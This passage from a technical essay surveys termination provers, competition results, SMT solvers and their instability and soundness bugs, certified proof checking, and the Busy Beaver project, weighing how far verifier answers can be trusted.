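    MINUS(s(x), s(y))  →  MINUS(x, y)
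    QUOT(s(x), s(y))   →  MINUS(x, y)
    QUOT(s(x), s(y))   →  QUOT(minus(x, y), s(y))

A chain that passes from QUOT to MINUS never returns, so an endless chain would eventually have to go from MINUS to MINUS forever or from QUOT to QUOT forever. Each MINUS-to-MINUS step shrinks the first argument from s(x) to x. Each QUOT-to-QUOT step changes it from s(x) to minus(x, y). We can count minus(x, y) as no larger than x, because neither rule for minus increases an expression's size under that count. The first argument therefore shrinks in QUOT-to-QUOT steps too, so no endless chain exists.

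According to Kassing, Vartanyan and Giesl (2024), almost all termination tools for rewriting use dependency pairs. They extended the method to relative termination, which allows some rules to apply forever as long as no endless run uses the other rules infinitely often. They added this extension to AProVE, a prover from RWTH Aachen University that also handles C programs.

### Proving that a program runs forever

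A failed search for a termination proof doesn't show that a program runs forever. For that, a prover can look for a recurrent set. This is a set of states in which the loop condition is true and from which at least one possible pass leads back into the set. If the program can reach such a set, it can run forever. One example is

    while x > 0:  x := x + y

The states with x > 0 and y ≥ 0 form a recurrent set, because the new x, x + y, is still positive and y doesn't change. If y is 1, x grows forever and no state repeats, so a tool that only checks for repeated states would miss this case. Provers can find recurrent sets by solving for unknown coefficients, as they do for ranking functions. PROTON, from Tata Consultancy Services, adds checks to a program's loops that detect a repeated state.

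The simplest endless run in a rewriting system is a loop, in which an expression turns into one that contains it. For example, if the only rule on strings of letters is ab → bbaa, the string aab becomes abbaa and then bbaabaa, which has aab in the middle, so the same two steps can repeat forever. AProVE searches for loops by extending the dependency pairs step by step until it reaches an expression that matches the one it started from.

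Other systems run forever without a loop. Here is one with four rules:

    rx → xr      rR → lxR
    xl → lx      Ll → Lr

In the run that starts from LrR, the marker r moves right until it meets R, where it adds an x and turns into l. The l then moves back to L and turns into r again. This produces LrxR, then LrxxR, and so on. No string in this run contains an earlier one. To prove that the run never ends, a prover has to show that for every n, the string with n copies of x leads to the string with n + 1. The competition results suggest that provers rarely find such proofs.

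### The 2026 Termination Competition

The competition grew out of a demonstration in Valencia in 2003. According to the Termination Portal's *Termination Competition*, participants wrote problems on a blackboard, the teams typed them into their laptops, and a team whose program succeeded shouted "solved". Today a computing cluster runs the tools on a shared database of problems. A tool answers YES for termination, NO for non-termination, or MAYBE. Under the 2019 rules, a tool gained one point for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one.

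*termCOMP '26* (Frohn 2026) is the organiser's account of the July 2026 competition, which had 11 categories for termination and two for bounds on running time. KoAT won both running-time categories, one of them together with LoAT. The table below shows the termination results, and its last column gives new proofs on problems from earlier years.

| Category | Winner | New proofs |
|---|---|---|
| String rewriting | MnM | MnM 131, Mint 9, Matchbox 4, AProVE 3 |
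| String rewriting, relative | Matchbox | Matchbox 3, MnM 1 |
| Term rewriting | AProVE | NTI 5 |
| Term rewriting, relative | AProVE | none listed |
| Term rewriting, innermost | AProVE | none |
| Term rewriting, equational | AProVE | none |
| Term rewriting, conditional | MU-TERM | none |
| Term rewriting, context-sensitive | MU-TERM | AProVE 1 |
| Integer transition systems | T2 | LoAT 3, Golem 1, KoAT 1 |
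| Logic programs | NTI+cTI | none |
| C programs | AProVE + KoAT + LoAT | AProVE 1 |

Strings are rows of letters, as in ab → bbaa, and terms are nested expressions such as minus(s(x), 0). The other labels on term rewriting refer to restrictions on the rules or additions to them. Integer transition systems are programs whose variables are whole numbers, like the loops with x and y above. T2, which won that category, is Terminator's successor.

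All the new proofs in the category with the most progress, including MnM's 131 and those by other tools, concern one family of problems that Reinis Cirpons submitted in 2025. Problems in a family tend to resemble each other, so a single technique may account for most of the gain. The tools found 16 new proofs in the other ten categories combined, and Frohn explicitly recorded no progress in four of those categories.

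A tool can also improve a lot without extending what provers as a group can do. Golem gave 459 more answers on integer transition systems than before, 309 of them YES and 150 NO. Only one of those answers was new, so other tools had already solved nearly all of the problems.

### Thirty hard examples

Jörg Endrullis contributed 30 new examples to the relative categories in 2026, under the description "non-looping non-terminating". They were meant to be of the hard kind, with endless runs but no loops. The tools did the following with the 16 string examples:

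- All the tools proved that one example terminates, with a certificate.
- Four tools found a loop in one example, also with a certificate.
- AProVE alone found non-looping endless runs in two examples, without certificates.
- AProVE gave a faulty termination proof for one example.
- No tool solved the rest.

The tools found certified loops in three of the 14 term examples and solved none of the others. If each result belongs to a different example, the tools gave apparently correct answers on 7 of the 30 examples, a wrong answer on one, and no answer on 22.

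The certified results also contradict the description of these five examples as systems that run forever without looping, because each result proves either termination or a loop. Either the description was wrong or the files did not contain the systems Endrullis intended. Syntax errors in the new string examples had already forced two reruns. The certificates were more reliable here than the human-supplied answers that competitions often use.

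AProVE's faulty proof is more worrying than a single error in a large competition would usually be. When several tools answer an easy problem, a wrong answer shows up as a disagreement. On three of these examples, AProVE was apparently the only tool to give its answer, and one of those three answers was wrong. Three cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but when only one prover can solve a problem, which is when a user needs it most, the user can't check its answer by running another.

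### Conflicts, bugs and failed certificates

Even when two tools disagree, people can't always tell which is right. VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting results on an integer transition system, so at least one of them was wrong, but the participants could not determine which. In the category for running-time bounds, a result from KoAT conflicted with one that LoAT had produced in 2019. Frohn wrote that KoAT was "presumably" right.

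NTI found all five new proofs in the main category for term rewriting, but Frohn noted a bug in NTI without specifying which answers it affected. MuVal had 94 errors on C programs after a last-minute update. AProVE and its partners won that category by 12 points. Frohn doesn't specify whether MuVal's errors were wrong answers or crashes. Crashes seem more likely if the ten-point penalty still applied, because 94 wrong answers would have put MuVal out of contention.

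Many certificates failed in both string categories. Frohn tentatively suggests that the system stopped Matchbox while it was still printing them. If so, the proofs may have been correct, but nobody can count them as checked. This kind of failure loses a tool points but misleads no one, whereas the faulty proof could have misled a user.

### Certification by CeTA

The competition has had categories for certified answers since 2007. René Thiemann and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck developed CeTA, the best-known checker for these certificates.

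For the division system above, the certificate would list the three dependency pairs, state which can follow each other, and define how to measure the size of minus(x, y). CeTA works out the pairs from the original rules and checks that none is missing. It then confirms that the measure falls where the proof requires and that no relevant rule raises it.

CeTA's developers wrote its checking functions in the proof assistant Isabelle and gave a machine-checked proof that if CeTA accepts a termination certificate for a system, the system terminates. Isabelle then generated the executable program from these functions. Users still have to trust Isabelle, its code generator, and the software that runs the program.

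CeTA can check only the techniques that somebody has formalised in Isabelle. Researchers develop new techniques faster than they formalise them, so a prover in certified mode has to leave some out, and we expect it to solve fewer problems.

In relative string rewriting in 2026, however, AProVE's certified version did better than its ordinary one. The same thing had happened in 2024. Kassing (2024), one of AProVE's developers, explained that the ordinary version used new dependency pairs, which the team had designed for terms and had not had time to optimise for strings, while the certified version still used the previous year's strategy. The 2024 gap therefore reflected how the team had set up the tool, not the effect of certification.

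### SV-COMP 2026

The Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests tools on C and Java programs. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB*, report the results. The main termination category had 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 always terminate and 800 can run forever. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The three medallists did as follows:

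| Tool | Correct | Correct but unconfirmed | Wrong | No valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 1,780 (82.9%) | 162 (7.5%) | 1 (0.05%) | 203 (9.5%) |
| UAutomizer | 1,558 (72.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 0 | 583 (27.2%) |
| AProVE | 1,011 (47.1%) | 42 (2.0%) | 0 | 1,093 (50.9%) |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the others, so it includes "unknown", time-outs and crashes. PROTON wrongly reported an endless run in a program that always terminates. This was the only error in the medallists' 4,559 definite answers, which is an impressive record for an undecidable problem. However, AProVE gave no valid answer on about half of the programs.

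The full results from SV-COMP (2026) include tools that did worse. Graves-CPA, which no team maintains any more, scored −994 in the termination category. MuVal's overall score was positive, but it scored −60 on BitVectors, a group of 34 programs where the fixed width of machine integers matters, as it did for the earlier loop that subtracts 2³².

A tool that gives no wrong answers at a competition may still have such bugs. AProVE had finished SV-COMP without a wrong answer, but in July 2026 Kassing (2026), in *(Update) New Version is Available!*, announced fixes to how it handles fixed-width signed integers and the initial values of global variables. Either the competition's programs had not exposed these errors or AProVE's developers had introduced them since.

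### The scoring rule and the 94% threshold

SV-COMP has used the same basic scoring since 2021, and Beyer and Strejček confirm it for 2026:

| Answer | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program terminates | +2 | −32 |
| The program can run forever | +1 | −16 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a tool has probability p of being right when it answers "terminates". Its expected score for that answer is

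    2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

This is positive only if p is greater than 16/17, or about 94%. For "can run forever" the expected score is 17p − 16, so the threshold is the same. Below that confidence, a tool has a higher expected score if it answers "unknown". Under the Termination Competition's 2019 rules, the threshold was 10/11, or about 91%.

These penalties discourage wild guessing, but they don't require soundness. A tool that was right in 97% of its "terminates" answers would average about one point per answer, half as much as a perfect tool. It could do this without proving anything, for example by using a language model to guess from the program's text. This may be acceptable for ranking research tools, but it would be a poor standard for deciding whether to deploy a dangerous system, where one false assurance could do far more harm than sixteen correct ones do good. The medallists'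 error rate was much lower than the scoring rule requires, presumably because their developers aimed for soundness and not just for points.

### Which answers get checked

In the termination category, SV-COMP requires a witness only for the answer "can run forever". Another tool, called a validator, has to confirm the witness before the answer earns points. PROTON gave 162 answers that matched the expected result but that no validator could confirm, so all of them must have been "can run forever".

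A tool that answers "terminates" may submit a witness, but the witness does not affect its score. The organisers only compare the answer with the expected result, because too few validators can handle the new witness format. Validation of these witnesses is still at an early stage. In SV-COMP's trial run, two of the four validators with a score finished below zero, because they lost more points for wrong verdicts than they gained for correct ones. Even these scores are uncertain, since the expected verdict on most witnesses comes from a vote among the validators themselves.

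A guarantee usually requires showing that a program terminates, and the two competitions have opposite weaknesses in testing this. CeTA provides very strong evidence that termination proofs are correct, but mostly for rewriting systems that nobody deploys. SV-COMP uses C programs, some from real software, but scores termination claims without checking a proof.

### From competition programs to other code

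Competitions are good at comparing tools because every tool gets the same programs, memory and time. SV-COMP also publishes the tools and the results so that others can repeat the runs. PROTON had also beaten UAutomizer to first place in the termination category at SV-COMP (2024), so its lead is not due to chance in a single year.

But the ranking depends on the choice of programs. SV-COMP has two more groups of termination tasks, taken from real software, which count towards a different category. On 215 tasks from Linux device drivers, UAutomizer scored 201 out of a possible 257 points and PROTON scored 37, so the medals would have been a poor guide to choosing a prover for drivers. On 32 tasks that involve uthash, a C library for hash tables, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored zero.

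The rankings also depend on how programs are weighted. The main termination category has four equally weighted groups, which range from 34 to 1,630 programs, so a program in the smallest group counts about 48 times as much as one in the largest. Symbiotic outscored AProVE by 1,789 points to 1,287 in the largest group, but AProVE did better in two of the others and took the bronze medal.

Developers also know most of the problems in advance. SV-COMP's programs are public, and during a training phase the organisers run each new version of a tool and return the results, so that its developers can fix bugs before the final evaluation. In 2026 they did 7.5 million verification runs in training and 1.07 million in one complete execution of the final evaluation. The Termination Portal's *Termination Competition 2025* (2025) describes a similar practice, with a first run, a week for fixing bugs,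 and then the final run. AProVE's July 2026 release included a strategy its developers had tuned for speed across the competition's categories.

Fixing the bugs that training runs reveal is legitimate, since later users won't encounter them and the organisers want better tools. But the final error rate is measured after these repairs, on the same programs that revealed the faults. The rate could be higher before the repairs or on new programs.

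Small differences between years may not reflect new methods. When Frohn, Kassing and Waldmann discussed some apparently new results on the community's mailing list, Kassing explained that AProVE had no new method for those problems. The prover keeps trying to improve some of its answers until time runs out, so a few change every year depending on what it finds just before the limit.

A prover's success rate depends heavily on who picks the problems. PROTON gave correct answers on at least 83% of SV-COMP's main termination programs, while all the tools together solved about 23% of Endrullis's examples. The two sets contain different kinds of problem, so the gap doesn't measure how much tuning helps. None of the competition figures estimates how often a prover would settle code that nobody has selected for a competition. To learn how a prover would do on code from an AI agent, a developer would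 have to run the prover on a random sample of that code, which neither competition draws.

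## SMT solvers and their unknown, unstable and wrong answers

Termination provers leave much of their arithmetic to SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which can find coefficients like those of 2x + y in the previous section. Most software verification tools also rely on SMT solvers. An SMT solver takes a formula and outputs "sat" if some choice of values makes it true, "unsat" if no choice does, or "unknown". To prove that a program never goes wrong, a verification tool writes a formula that describes a run in which the program goes wrong. If the solver correctly outputs "unsat", no such run exists.

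Two of the most widely used solvers are Z3, which began at Microsoft, and cvc5, from Stanford and the University of Iowa. Both can run out of time, fail to reprove something after a harmless edit, or give a wrong answer. Wrong answers seem to be rare, but they matter most, because verification tools generally accept an "unsat" answer without checking it.

### The solving loop

This line of code should put the larger of a and b into m:

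    if a > b then m := a else m := b

To prove that m is at least a afterwards, we look for a run in which it isn't. The solver gives each basic statement a letter:

- p: a > b
- q: m = a
- r: m = b
- s: m < a

A faulty run must satisfy three clauses. They are "not p or q", because the code sets m to a when a > b, "p or r", because it sets m to b otherwise, and "s", because the result is wrong. One component, the SAT solver, looks for true-or-false values for the letters and ignores their meaning. Another, the theory solver, checks whether the chosen statements can all hold at once. They proceed as follows:

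1. The SAT solver has to make s true. It guesses that p is true, and the first clause then makes q true.
2. The theory solver receives a > b, m = a and m < a. The last two contradict each other, so it returns a new clause, "not q or not s".
3. Since s is true, q must now be false. The first clause then makes p false, and the second makes r true.
4. The theory solver receives a ≤ b, m = b and m < a. Together they imply b < a ≤ b, which is impossible, so it returns "p or not r or not s".
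5. No values for the letters satisfy all five clauses. The solver outputs "unsat", and the code is correct.

The new clauses make the method practical. If the formula had 50 more letters, the clause from step 2 would at once rule out all 2⁵⁰ ways of completing the first guess.

Suppose we had tried to prove the false claim that m is always greater than a. Then s would be m ≤ a, and the theory solver would accept the first guess. The SMT solver would output "sat" with values such as a = 1, b = 0 and m = 1, and anyone could check that these values break the claim.

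*Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver of this design for program verification, written in 13,612 lines of code, compared with 519,367 for Z3. Besides its arithmetic component, the solver has one that tracks which expressions are equal, so it can infer f(x) = f(y) from x = y for any function f.

### Which formulas are decidable

If a formula has no quantifiers ("for every" or "there exists") and its theory is decidable, this loop can always finish, given enough time. This includes formulas about equality between expressions and about bit-vectors, which are numbers with a fixed number of bits, as in computer memory. Linear integer arithmetic, which allows multiplying a variable only by a constant, is decidable even with quantifiers, as Mojżesz Presburger proved in 1929.

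Multiplying integer variables together makes satisfiability undecidable, because the formulas include the equations of Hilbert's tenth problem. Quantified statements about arbitrary functions are undecidable too, since they include first-order logic. Both problems are semi-decidable, because a search can confirm every "sat" answer for the equations and every "unsat" answer for first-order logic. Program verifiers routinely combine quantifiers, functions and integer arithmetic, and for that combination no algorithm can confirm either all the "sat" answers or all the "unsat" answers.

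Solvers handle multiplication with methods that work on some formulas. In bit-blasting, the solver limits each variable to, say, eight bits and translates the multiplication into a logic circuit. This finds small solutions fast, but if it finds none, a larger one may still exist. In incremental linearisation, the solver replaces x × y with a new variable z and drops the requirement that z equal x × y. If it then finds the candidate solution x = 2, y = 3 and z = 7, it adds a linear fact that rules this out, such as "if x = 2 then z = 2y", and solves again.

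*Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2026) tests the second method against established solvers. Bit-blasting suits some large groups of test problems, including one from the termination prover AProVE, because their solutions tend to be small numbers. Another group has 1,100 problems from number theory, many of which require writing a number as a sum of three cubes. Some of these have no small solutions. The first solution found for 33, in 2019, uses 16-digit numbers.

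### Instantiating quantifiers by patterns

Shah and colleagues illustrate quantifiers with a loop that runs through a list a and keeps an upper bound u on the elements so far. The programmer supplies the claim that before pass i, a[j] ≤ u for every j from 0 to i − 1. The verifier must prove that the claim is still true after the pass, so it gives the solver a formula in which the claim is true before the pass but afterwards a[k] is greater than the new u for some position k ≤ i.

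The solver can't try the claim for every integer j, so the verifier attaches the pattern a[j] to it. The solver then uses the claim for each j for which a[j] already appears in the formula. Since a[k] appears, the solver adds the instance "if 0 ≤ k < i, then a[k] ≤ u". Its ordinary loop then finds a contradiction in both remaining cases. If k < i, the instance contradicts the assumption that a[k] exceeds the new u, because the new u is never less than the old one. If k = i, the assumption fails because the code has just made the new u at least as large as a[i]. The full formula has about 6,000 lines because the verifier includes many background axioms.

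A badly chosen pattern can make the solver miss a simple proof. For example, the axiom "f(g(x)) = x for every x" contradicts the facts g(a) = g(b) and a ≠ b, because applying f to both sides of g(a) = g(b) gives a = b. If the pattern is f(g(x)), the solver never uses the axiom, because f appears nowhere in the facts. It runs out of instances that match the pattern and has to output "unknown", since an instance it has not tried might still produce a contradiction. With the pattern g(x), it finds the proof immediately.

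A pattern can also match too often. If the axiom is "h(x) < h(x + 1) for every x" and the pattern is h(x), then matching h(0) produces h(1), matching h(1) produces h(2), and so on forever. Sundance initially limits each batch of instances to 85, so that the SAT solver can find a contradiction before thousands more are added.

### Unknown answers and timeouts

*21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026) sets out the rules of the solvers' annual contest. A solver has 20 minutes per formula in the main track, and an answer of "unknown" does not count as an error. Another track uses only satisfiable formulas and requires the solver to output values that satisfy them. The table shows how many of that track's formulas cvc5 solved within 24 seconds in 2026, according to *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang,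 Zheng and colleagues, 2026). None of these formulas has quantifiers.

| Formulas | Decidable? | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | yes | 714 | 714 (100%) |
| Floating-point numbers | yes | 6,249 | 6,220 (99.5%) |
| Bit-vectors | yes | 1,909 | 1,674 (87.7%) |
| Linear real arithmetic | yes | 599 | 453 (75.6%) |
| Nonlinear real arithmetic | yes | 936 | 688 (73.5%) |
| Linear integer arithmetic | yes | 1,770 | 1,091 (61.6%) |
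| Nonlinear integer arithmetic | no | 1,901 | 761 (40.0%) |
| Equality with bit-vectors | yes | 437 | 172 (39.4%) |

Nonlinear integer problems, the only undecidable group, had one of the two lowest success rates, but a decidable group did slightly worse. Undecidability can't explain the failures on nonlinear integers, because all these problems have solutions and a program that tried every combination of integers would eventually find one for each.

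Time was a much bigger obstacle. In 2025 cvc5 solved 2,940 of 7,516 such problems within 24 seconds, but SMT-COMP (2025) reports that it solved 6,221 within the full 20 minutes. Another solver, Yices2, solved 6,673.

A solver's settings also affect how many problems it can solve. Wang and colleagues had AI agents adjust cvc5's options for about nine weeks without changing its algorithms. The tuned version solved 640 of 919 nonlinear integer problems from 2026 within 24 seconds, up from 481 before tuning. The agents had not used these problems for tuning. Some of the gain could come from hardware, because the two versions ran on different machines. But the tuned version did worse on nonlinear real arithmetic, which suggests that the new settings helped on some kinds of problems and hurt on others.

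Problems with quantifiers are often harder. The next table, from SMT-COMP (2025), gives the best solver's results over 20 minutes in six groups that include both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

| Formulas | Decidable? | Best solver | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality, no quantifiers | yes | Yices2 | 3,821 of 3,821 (100%) |
| Bit-vectors, no quantifiers | yes | Bitwuzla-MachBV | 10,523 of 10,703 (98.3%) |
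| Linear integers, quantifiers | yes | Z3-alpha | 234 of 300 (78.0%) |
| Equality and nonlinear arithmetic, quantifiers | no | cvc5 | 6,722 of 10,232 (65.7%) |
| Equality, quantifiers | no | cvc5 | 1,714 of 4,426 (38.7%) |
| Arrays and nonlinear integers, quantifiers | no | SMTInterpol | 9 of 78 (11.5%) |

Here the undecidable groups do come last. The solvers also failed in different ways. SMT-COMP's *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025) lists all 2,712 of cvc5's failures on quantified equality as timeouts, and more time might have turned some of them into answers. SMT-COMP's *ANIA (Single Query Track)* (2025), which covers the last row, lists only 7 of SMTInterpol's 69 failures as timeouts. In the other 62, the solver stopped early without an answer, so a longer limit would not have helped.

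These percentages probably understate how often solvers succeed in everyday use. Winterer and colleagues removed from the main track's pool every formula that all solvers had solved in under a second in earlier years, and many everyday formulas may be that easy.

Collections from finished projects have the opposite bias. Shah and colleagues tested solvers on 11,674 formulas from projects in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Z3 solved 98.0% within a minute, while cvc5 and another solver, Alt-Ergo, each solved about 70%. The programmers had used Z3, and when it failed on a formula they would have rewritten their code or annotations until it succeeded. The collection contains only the successful versions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often Z3 succeeds on the first attempt.

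### Proofs that fail after a harmless change

Renaming a variable or reordering the assumptions can change which letter the SAT solver guesses first, even though it doesn't affect whether the formula is satisfiable. The first guess affects which clauses the solver learns and which quantifier instances it creates, so a proof that took two seconds may then take an hour, which researchers call instability.

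The 2023 Mariposa study, by Yi Zhou and colleagues, introduced a way to measure solver instability. They took formulas from verification projects, produced many equivalent variants of each, and recorded how many the solver could still solve within the time limit. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) reports that the changes included renaming symbols and reordering assertions, and that both Z3 and cvc5 were unstable on some formulas from Dafny and F*, a similar language.

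In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) ran the two solvers on 60,000 variants of formulas from two kinds of bug-finding tool and from SMT-COMP, changing only the order of the assertions. If a solver settled every variant of a formula, they counted the formula as unstable when the standard deviation of the running times was at least the mean. If some variants timed out, they counted it as unstable when the share that succeeded was clearly between 5% and 95%.

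Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen formulas were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the formulas. Among hard formulas, which had timed out for at least one of the solvers, the range was 1% to 29%. The 29% was for Z3 on formulas from bounded model checking, which searches for program errors within a limited number of steps. Choosing formulas that had timed out favours those near the time limit, where a small change in speed turns success into failure, so the lower range is the better guide to an ordinary workload.

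Even a low failure rate is a nuisance in a large project. Suppose a program has 1,000 proofs and each has an independent 0.5% chance of failing after an edit elsewhere. On average five proofs will fail, and the chance that none does is below 1%. The programmer then has to find out whether the edit introduced a bug or the solver failed to prove something that is still true.

Instability wastes time, but a timeout doesn't certify anything false. Instability can also help the user. For some formulas that took Z3 or cvc5 many minutes, Evans and colleagues found an ordering of the assertions that took almost no time. A user who is stuck can shuffle the assertions and try again, and a correct proof found this way is as good as one found at the first attempt.

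Another remedy, normalisation, rewrites each formula into a standard form before the solver starts, so that many equivalent versions become identical. It only approximates a perfect standard form, but it made solvers significantly more stable in its developers' tests. Other tools remove irrelevant assumptions or identify the quantified axioms that cause instability.

### Wrong answers

A wrong "unsat" is much worse than a wrong "sat", because it certifies faulty code as correct and comes with no values to check. A wrong "sat" is usually a false alarm, and substituting the solver's values into the formula reveals the error.

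Researchers look for both kinds of error by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. The difficulty is knowing the correct answer for a new formula. Dominik Winterer, Chengyu Zhang and Zhendong Su solved this in 2020 in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* by combining two formulas with known answers so that the answer to the combination was also known.

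Suppose the first formula is "x × x = 9 and x > 0", and the second is "y < 0". Both are satisfiable. We introduce a new variable z to stand for x + y, so that z − y equals x and z − x equals y. Replacing one x in the first formula and the y in the second gives:

    (z − y) × x = 9  and  x > 0  and  z − x < 0

This formula must be satisfiable, even though it looks different, because we can keep the old values of x and y and set z to their sum, as in x = 3, y = −1 and z = 2. A solver that outputs "unsat" for it has a bug. In four months the method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5. Of these, 29 were soundness bugs, meaning that the solver could give a wrong answer.

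Later that year the three published a simpler method, in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*. They replaced one operator in an existing formula with another that takes the same kind of input, such as < with ≥. This can change the correct answer, so they ran two solvers on each new formula and looked for disagreements. In a year of testing they found 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 soundness bugs and many crashes. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (2020) also altered existing formulas, without using the solvers' source code.

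Fuzzers were still finding bugs five years later. *Once4All* (Maolin Sun, Yibiao Yang and Yuming Zhou, 2025) used a language model to read the solvers' documentation and write programs that generate formulas, including formulas that use newer features. It found 43 confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, and the developers had fixed 40 of them by publication.

The AI agents that tuned cvc5 found errors by accident. Wang and colleagues recorded 6,661 cases in which cvc5 output values that did not satisfy the formula, across 111 measurement runs with unusual combinations of options. They suspect bugs in cvc5. A separate program checked the values every time, so none of these settings was kept. The final settings produced no wrong answer that the checks could detect on 78,844 competition problems.

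These studies prove that mature solvers contain soundness bugs, and they help developers fix those bugs. They can also show where the bugs tend to be, though the mix of bugs they find depends on the method. Soundness bugs made up 64% of the first 2020 total and 22% of the second, probably because the first method was designed to detect wrong answers.

But a bug hunt can't show how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. The number of bugs found depends on how long people search, and they search among strange formulas because those are most likely to trigger bugs. A bug that requires three rare options might never affect a user, while another might affect a common kind of formula every day.

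Competition results give a little more information about how often solvers give wrong answers. The six winners in the 2025 table gave 23,023 answers, and SMT-COMP recorded no errors for them. Here too the problems are public, so the formulas aren't a random sample of anyone's everyday queries. If they were, we could be 95% confident that the error rate on those queries was below about 1 in 7,700.

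The scoring can also miss errors. When nobody knows the correct answer to a formula, Winterer and colleagues count any answer as correct unless reliable solvers disagree, in which case they drop the formula. If only one solver answers, a wrong answer counts as correct. The termination competition has the same weakness, since there was nothing to contradict AProVE's answers to the hardest examples.

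### Solvers that output proofs

An "unsat" can come with a certificate too. For the code that computes m, the certificate could consist of the three original clauses and the two that the theory solver added. A checker confirms that q and s can't both be true, that not-p, r and s can't all be true, and that no values for the letters satisfy all five clauses.

Sundance writes such a record for every "unsat". Shah and colleagues checked all the proofs from their evaluation, and every check succeeded except one, which timed out. Their checker can call other SMT solvers to confirm the steps from individual theories. When it does, users still have to trust a solver, but on much smaller questions than the original formula.

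Producing proofs can make a solver much less effective. The table shows the percentage of formulas that each solver settled within a minute. Verus is a verifier for Rust programs, and its row uses formulas that were not used in developing Sundance.

| Source | Z3, no proofs | Z3, proofs | cvc5, proofs | Sundance, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | 99.8% | 97.7% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Dafny | 98.0% | 66.5% | 69.8% | 73.7% |
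| F* | 97.8% | 97.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |

Turning on proof production hardly reduced Z3's performance on F* problems, but it made Z3 lose nearly a third of its answers on Dafny problems. The effect therefore depends on the workload, and a team would have to measure it on its own code. Z3's proofs also omit many small steps and do not cover all of its features. cvc5's most complete proof format has two checkers, one of them written in Lean.

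Despite these options, Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs. When Dafny or Verus accepts a program, the guarantee normally depends on several hundred thousand lines of solver code being correct and on the verifier translating the program into the right formula. That is a lot of code to trust in a safety argument, especially if an AI system wrote the program and could try many versions until one passed.

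AI systems have also started to write solvers. In *Vibe-Coded and Tuned*, Janota and Jakubův (2026) supervised language-model agents that wrote a solver for linear real arithmetic in about 35,000 lines of code. After automatic tuning, it outperformed the solver that had won that category at SMT-COMP 2026. The agents fuzzed their code constantly, which will have removed many bugs but cannot show that none are left.

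Checking slows SAT solvers too. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) describes the research group's entries in the 2026 SAT competition, including a parallel solver that checks its proofs while it runs. The group says this solver performed significantly worse overall than their main entry but offers extremely high confidence in its results.

### Several solvers at once, and their use at Amazon

Different solvers fail on different formulas, so running several in parallel settles more of them. Janota and Jakubův reran the 2026 competition's 519 problems in linear real arithmetic with five solver configurations and found only 8 that none of them solved.

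Running several solvers on the same formula helps with timeouts and instability, but its effect on wrong answers depends on how the user combines the results. Taking the first answer is fast but exposes the user to the bugs of every solver in the group. Waiting for two solvers to agree catches errors they don't share, but it takes longer and gives "unknown" for every formula that only one solver can settle.

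Amazon Web Services uses the first approach to check its customers' policies on who may read or change their data. These policies interact in ways that are easy to get wrong. An Amazon tool called Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and adds a condition, such as that the requester is outside the company. If the solver outputs "sat", its values describe an outsider's request that the policy would allow. If it outputs "unsat", the policy keeps outsiders out. Neha Rungta of Amazon reported in *A Billion SMT Queries a Day* (2022) that the service handled a billion queries a day, and that it ran several solvers and used whichever finished first.

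Amazon also verified the program that enforces the policies. Aleks Chakarov and colleagues rewrote it in Dafny over four years and put it into service in 2024, as they describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2025). Other Amazon services call it a billion times a second. The solver ran before the program went into use, so a timeout could delay the programmers but not affect a customer. Evans and colleagues list this project among the industrial projects that ran into instability.

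A wrong "unsat" in Zelkova could lead a customer to believe that exposed data was private. At a billion queries a day, an error rate of one in ten million would mean 100 wrong answers daily, and a test of 23,000 answers would almost certainly find no errors at that rate. Amazon could narrow the uncertainty by rerunning a random sample of its "unsat" queries with proofs turned on and checking the proofs.

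## The Busy Beaver project and the halting problem for small machines

The success rates of termination provers and SMT solvers depend on who chose the problems. The Busy Beaver project avoids this by trying to determine whether each Turing machine of a given size halts. In 2024 its volunteers finished the five-state machines, with a proof that a proof assistant checked in full. About 1,300 six-state machines remain undecided, and some lead to questions that resemble the Collatz conjecture.

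### The Busy Beaver number

Each of these machines works on an endless row of cells, all of which contain 0 at the start. It reads one cell at a time. For each combination of state (A, B, C and so on) and symbol (0 or 1), an instruction specifies what to write, whether to move left or right, and which state comes next. The machine halts when it meets a combination that has no instruction. This one has two states:

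| State | Reading 0 | Reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to A | no instruction (halt) |

The Busy Beaver number S(n), which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine started on a blank tape takes before it halts. It exists because there are only finitely many n-state machines. Anyone who knows S(n) can decide halting for all of them. For example, S(4) is 107, so a four-state machine that is still running after 107 steps will never stop. A program that computed S(n) for every n would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. This is true even though the machines start on a blank tape, because a machine with more states can write its own input first.

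People can still find individual values. In 1963 Radó called the situation for S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a proof of its value twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, the running time of a machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found the year before. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) presents the proof. A computer can easily confirm that Marxen and Buntrock's machine halts after 47,176,870 steps. The hard part was to show that every other five-state machine either halts no later or runs forever.

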